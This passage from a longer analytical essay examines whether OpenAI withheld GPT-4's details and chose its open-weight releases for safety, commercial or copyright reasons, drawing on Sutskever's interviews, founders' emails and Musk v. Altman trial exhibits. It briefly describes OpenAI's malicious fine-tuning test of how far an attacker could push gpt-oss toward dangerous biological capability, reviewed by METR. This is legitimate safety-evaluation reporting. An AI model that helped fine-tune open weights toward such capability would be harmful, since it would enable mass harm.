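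OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. It concluded that the release would not, in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

OpenAI had an outside group, METR, review its malicious fine-tuning method in the two areas where OpenAI had used it (METR, 2025). METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, so the review falls short of the independent decision that Whittlestone wanted.

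OpenAI's question about whether an attacker could bring the model up to High sets a fixed limit, while its question about what a release adds to existing open models sets one that moves, because every release raises the baseline for the next. A series of small steps, each harmless compared with the last, could end at a model that nobody would have released in one go. Comparing a release with existing models is still sensible, since withholding a capability that people can already download protects no one, but the comparison cannot replace the fixed limit.

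For weights, then, the conclusion begins to hold when a determined attacker could train a model to give serious help with mass harm, beyond what other available tools provide, and defenders could not prepare in time. GPT-4 was almost certainly below that level, since the much stronger o3 did not reach High two years later and OpenAI was willing to release the weights of models weaker than o3. OpenAI could not have been sure of this in March 2023, but Sutskever said at the time that capability was not yet high enough for safety to be the main reason.

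The level is harder to set for methods, because the harm depends on what other developers do with them. Some details, such as a rough description of the data, may never become dangerous to disclose.

### The forecast

In January 2025, less than two years after Sutskever's "we were wrong", Altman came close to saying the opposite. When a user asked during a Reddit question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would consider publishing research, Altman was in favour. He personally thought that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), but he said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just attracted worldwide attention with its open-weight model R1, and Altman conceded that OpenAI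 would have less of a lead than in earlier years.

OpenAI released gpt-oss about six months later. It is OpenAI's only entry in a timeline of key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026, which Lambert (2026) presented in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard.

Outside OpenAI, too, Sutskever's view has not become obvious to everyone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many developers, had open weights. Politicians in Washington had recently debated a ban on open models and decided against it. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026.

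The forecast is more accurate if "open-sourcing" has its strict meaning. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most developers of "open" models now keep their data to themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, though not necessarily because they think disclosure is dangerous. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The strongest models also remain closed. On 1 September 2026, the top four on the benchmark index that Mozilla used were closed, and the next four were open.

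Sutskever was therefore wrong, so far, about what people would come to believe, but he could still be right that open-sourcing is unwise. Use by millions of developers shows that open models are cheap and useful, which he never denied. Altman's remark is also weak evidence against him, since Altman did not argue that the danger had passed. The narrowing gap shows that secrecy preserves a lead for only a limited time, but this doesn't make release safe, and if anything it makes the danger more pressing. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can do what Claude Fable 5.1 could do about three months earlier, then the dangerous abilities of Claude Fable 5.1, so far as the benchmarks capture them, are now available for download, with no company monitoring their use.

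The narrow gap weakens the case for one company acting alone. If other developers release equivalent models a few months later, OpenAI's restraint in publishing protects the public only for those months. A longer delay would require several developers to hold back together, or governments to make them. Sutskever's argument, if it is sound, supports a common rule better than it supports one company's publishing policy.

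### Sutskever after OpenAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He does not appear to have withdrawn his 2023 answer, and SSI has been more secretive than OpenAI. By August 2026 it had published no research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI to the public gradually and in advance, because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it: "You've got to be showing the thing." This is an argument for letting people use a model, which a company can do without disclosing how it works.

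Sutskever kept to that distinction in the same conversation. When Patel asked how machines might learn as efficiently as people do, he replied that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and that this was one that wasn't. He testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026, but the account in Piedmont Exedra (2026) covers OpenAI's need for computing power, Musk's demand for control and the dismissal of Altman, and does not mention open-sourcing.

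## Safety or commercial advantage: the evidence on motive

Sutskever gave both competition and safety as reasons for keeping GPT-4's methods secret, but ranked competition higher. Some critics thought safety was little more than a pretext for protecting OpenAI's business.

### The charge

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented on Vincent's interview that Sutskever seemed to mean "'business sense' rather than 'safety sense'" when he said it did not make sense to open-source AI. Downes thought OpenAI was taking value from the community that had made its work possible instead of giving back to it. His evidence was circumstantial. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and later set up a "capped-profit" company, which limits its investors' returns, to secure billions of dollars, mainly from Microsoft.

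Karen Hao had made a similar charge in a February 2020 investigation for MIT Technology Review. After three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews, Hao reported that fierce competitiveness and growing pressure for money had eroded the company's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Hao's account could not have been devised to explain the sale of access to GPT-3 or the withholding of details about GPT-4, because it predates both.

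Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, sued OpenAI in February 2024. He alleged that it was keeping GPT-4's design secret for commercial reasons and not for safety, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. He also said OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). In a second suit that year, he asked the court to make OpenAI open-source its research findings, Fortune reported.

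Musk stood to gain if OpenAI had to publish. OpenAI (2024) replied that he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom". His interest is a reason to check his claims against the documents, many of which are public because of his lawsuit.

### Copyright as an alternative explanation

Fear of lawsuits is another possible motive. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web and some of it probably copyrighted. When GPT-4 came out, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing developers of image generators over their training material. A developer that lists its sources makes it easier for copyright owners to find out whether it used their work.

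Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was one reason for keeping the data secret. Sutskever replied, "My view of this is that training data is technology." He said OpenAI withheld it for "pretty much the same reason" it withheld the number of parameters. Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material, and Sutskever did not reply.

Few executives would answer that question without a lawyer, so his silence is not an admission. His claim that data is technology also has some merit, because selecting and cleaning training text takes skill that rivals would like to copy. But OpenAI may also have kept its training data secret to avoid liability, and he did not deny that this was a reason.

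Copyright cannot explain the whole list of omissions, because nobody could sue OpenAI for infringement over GPT-4's parameter count or the chips it was trained on. It better explains why OpenAI kept the training data for gpt-oss secret in 2025. OpenAI had judged the weights safe to release, so danger is a poor explanation for withholding the data. Fear of lawsuits and fear of rivals both remain plausible. The legal risk also remains. *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026) reported that an American appeals court revived a suit by the news outlets Raw Story and AlterNet on 4 December 2026.

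### The founders' emails, 2015 to 2018

The founders were planning exceptions to openness before OpenAI existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* transcribes their emails, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the many that became trial exhibits. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed to the whole plan. In October Altman suggested a safety board to be a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The public announcement three weeks later contained no such exceptions.

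On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his OpenAI co-founders a message from Demis Hassabis, head of Google's DeepMind. Hassabis objected that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous, and he linked to a blog post on the subject. Sutskever replied within the hour, discussing the post's scenario of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He reasoned that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

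Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that openness was "definitely the right strategy" for now, and perhaps somewhat longer, because it would help OpenAI to recruit. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, and the exchange became Exhibit 516.

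This is good evidence that Sutskever had a safety reason for secrecy early on. He gave it privately, when OpenAI was three weeks old and had no product or revenue to protect. The founders were also open about the idea. In March 2016, a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and Musk approved it.

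The email is hard to reconcile with "we were wrong", though, if Sutskever meant that he had changed his mind, because even in 2016 he did not believe that OpenAI should share its science permanently. His private reason for openness was that it helped with hiring. Musk had a similar view of the launch announcement, writing that its "whole point" was to attract top talent. OpenAI was competing with Google for a small number of researchers, and its early openness helped. Critics who contrast an idealistic OpenAI in 2015 with a commercial one in 2023 therefore exaggerate the change.

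The email is also weak evidence that safety caused the secrecy of 2023. Sutskever had tied secrecy to the approach of an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, but in 2023 he said models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason. OpenAI therefore became secretive before it reached the point he had described.

Two of OpenAI's leaders received a competitive argument for secrecy a few months before OpenAI published its Charter. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He warned that if OpenAI kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was right (Exhibit 749). In April OpenAI published the Charter, which gave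 only safety and security as reasons to publish less. The exhibits do not show that Karpathy's argument influenced that wording.

### Openness as a competitive tool

The messages of 2022 are more awkward for OpenAI, because in them its leaders discussed releasing a model to weaken competitors, mainly Stability AI. That company had become prominent that year by releasing an image generator that anyone could download.

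In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath (2026) published a text exchange between Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible and to "maximize our chance of maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she wrote that rushing out a release within weeks because Stability was about to open-source a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations".

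On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed the board about open-source strategy. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from the trial evidence. Altman wanted to build a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

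Investors back a new laboratory because they expect it to sell something. If a free model is already as good as the laboratory's own, the laboratory has little to sell until it builds a much better one, which costs far more. OpenAI would lose little by giving away a model two years behind its best, as long as it kept the best one to itself.

In the passage, Altman gave a competitive reason for wanting to release the model. A defender of OpenAI could argue that the plan also had a safety benefit, since fewer laboratories might mean a slower and more careful race, but Altman did not make that argument there. He and his colleagues may have discussed safety elsewhere, and by 2022 they had some grounds for thinking a GPT-3-level model safe to release, but that would explain only why OpenAI was free to release it.

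Sutskever's text also seems to conflict with what he told Vincent. In 2022 he wanted OpenAI to open-source more to hurt a rival, but by March 2023 he was calling open-sourcing "a bad idea". His view that weak models are fine to release and strong ones are not can explain the difference, but his earlier aim was still commercial.

OpenAI was also negotiating with Microsoft at the time. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, talks on a further $10 billion began in the summer of 2022. The resulting 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. Publishing GPT-4's methods would have given Microsoft's competitors, for free, part of what Microsoft was paying for. OpenAI therefore had a strong incentive to keep them secret. But the filing is one side's account, and Heath quotes no message in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to publish less.

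### Musk v. Altman

The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

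The court therefore did not decide why OpenAI had become less open. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit and never reached the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Even a successful appeal might not establish OpenAI's motive, because his central claims concerned money and control of the nonprofit. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) concluded that the trial had revealed an industry consumed by power struggles and profit motives. That is a fair impression of the testimony, but little of it was about publishing.

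What evidence there was came mostly from the defence. According to a KTVU reporter's paraphrase of its closing argument, OpenAI said it had removed the "open source" mission from its certificate of incorporation to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress. In a version of the certificate among the exhibits, the corporation will "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit, while the copy OpenAI filed in California in 2017 has "seek to open source". A company could give this explanation because it feared either a reckless race or a loss of market share. If the paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI mentioned competitors but did not explicitly mention safety.

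OpenAI's lawyers also challenged Musk's own commitment to openness. They asked about his "Yup" and whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model, Grok. "No, but it will," he answered, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running account of the trial. The exchange damages Musk's credibility as a champion of openness, but it has no bearing on why OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret.

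The clearest testimony for a safety motive came from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board. He said it had not been his experience "that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety". Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he was not describing the decision about GPT-4.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Since fear of misuse and fear of rivals can both lead to secrecy, the fact that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods is little help in telling them apart. The rule for updating odds on evidence makes this precise:

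new odds of safety over commerce = old odds × P(conduct if safety) / P(conduct if commerce)

A company's conduct is evidence of its motive only when safety and profit would lead it to do different things. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety-minded laboratory would have withheld the methods with probability 0.80 and a profit-minded one with probability 0.95. Someone who began with even odds between the two motives would end with odds of about 0.84 to 1 for safety over profit, which is hardly a change.

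OpenAI's leaders also saw competition as part of their mission. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman wrote that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In October 2020, after Musk had publicly criticised the exclusive licensing of GPT-3, Altman texted him that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the least compromising way to get them. Someone who believes that the world is safer if OpenAI wins will see protecting its lead as a safety measure. That belief may be sincere, but it is also convenient, because it lets OpenAI's leaders justify almost anything that helps the business as good for humanity.

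People's motives also differed. Murati and Sutskever disagreed about tactics in a single exchange of texts, and a company's decision can rest on several people's reasons.

The table sets out some situations in which the motives would pull apart.

| Situation | If safety comes first | If commercial advantage comes first | If copyright risk comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chooses which details to withhold | Withhold what would help someone do harm | Withhold what would help rivals catch up | Withhold the training data |
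| Other developers overtake a model | Review the secrecy and end it if the danger has passed | End it once the details are worthless to rivals | Keep the data secret while lawsuits are possible |
| Releasing an older model would hurt a rival | Release it only if it is safe, whatever the effect on the rival | Release it | Release the weights without the data |
| A disclosure would help both rivals and public safety | Disclose | Withhold | No effect |
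| A finding is dangerous but of little use to rivals | Withhold | Publish for the prestige | No effect |

### The test of conduct

Commercial advantage explains the omissions from the GPT-4 report better than safety does. The report withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, which would have helped a well-funded rival plan its own training run but would have been of little use to a criminal.

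OpenAI's motive is less clear from what it did after other developers overtook each model. It ended its restriction on GPT-2's weights after nine months, as a safety-minded laboratory would. It has still not disclosed GPT-4's size, although anyone can now download much stronger models. Safety hardly explains this, and the number must also have little commercial value by now. The most likely explanation is that nothing obliges OpenAI to reconsider.

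The messages of 2022 are strong evidence of a commercial motive for releasing models, which was to hurt rivals. The evidence from the 2025 release of gpt-oss is more mixed. OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become in an attacker's hands, but it released the model after DeepSeek's success had put it under pressure. Both episodes are consistent with OpenAI choosing what to release for competitive reasons, within limits set by safety.

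OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 bears on whether the company shares safety information when doing so could harm its own interests. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who regarded talking to the outside evaluator METR as part of the job, reported being told that the problem was the manner of those communications.

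If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished the kind of sharing that it had expected, in its Charter, to become more important. But a laboratory with dangerous research to protect also needs confidentiality rules, and outsiders do not know what information was involved. The dismissals are therefore weaker evidence of motive than OpenAI's publication of its loss figures in November, which gave competitors useful information for the sake of common safety limits.

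The strongest evidence for a security motive is a joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI made on 5 December 2026. They announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

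Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the companies' silence, and it does not explain why they kept the names of the affected algorithms secret. Those names would not help a rival build a better model, and each company gave up the scientific credit that comes with publishing a major result. Disclosure could also cause a specific harm, because an attacker who knew the methods might be able to read or forge protected messages before their owners had switched to newer standards. Business may still explain part of the silence, since the companies gained publicity and the methods might have revealed something about how their unreleased models work.
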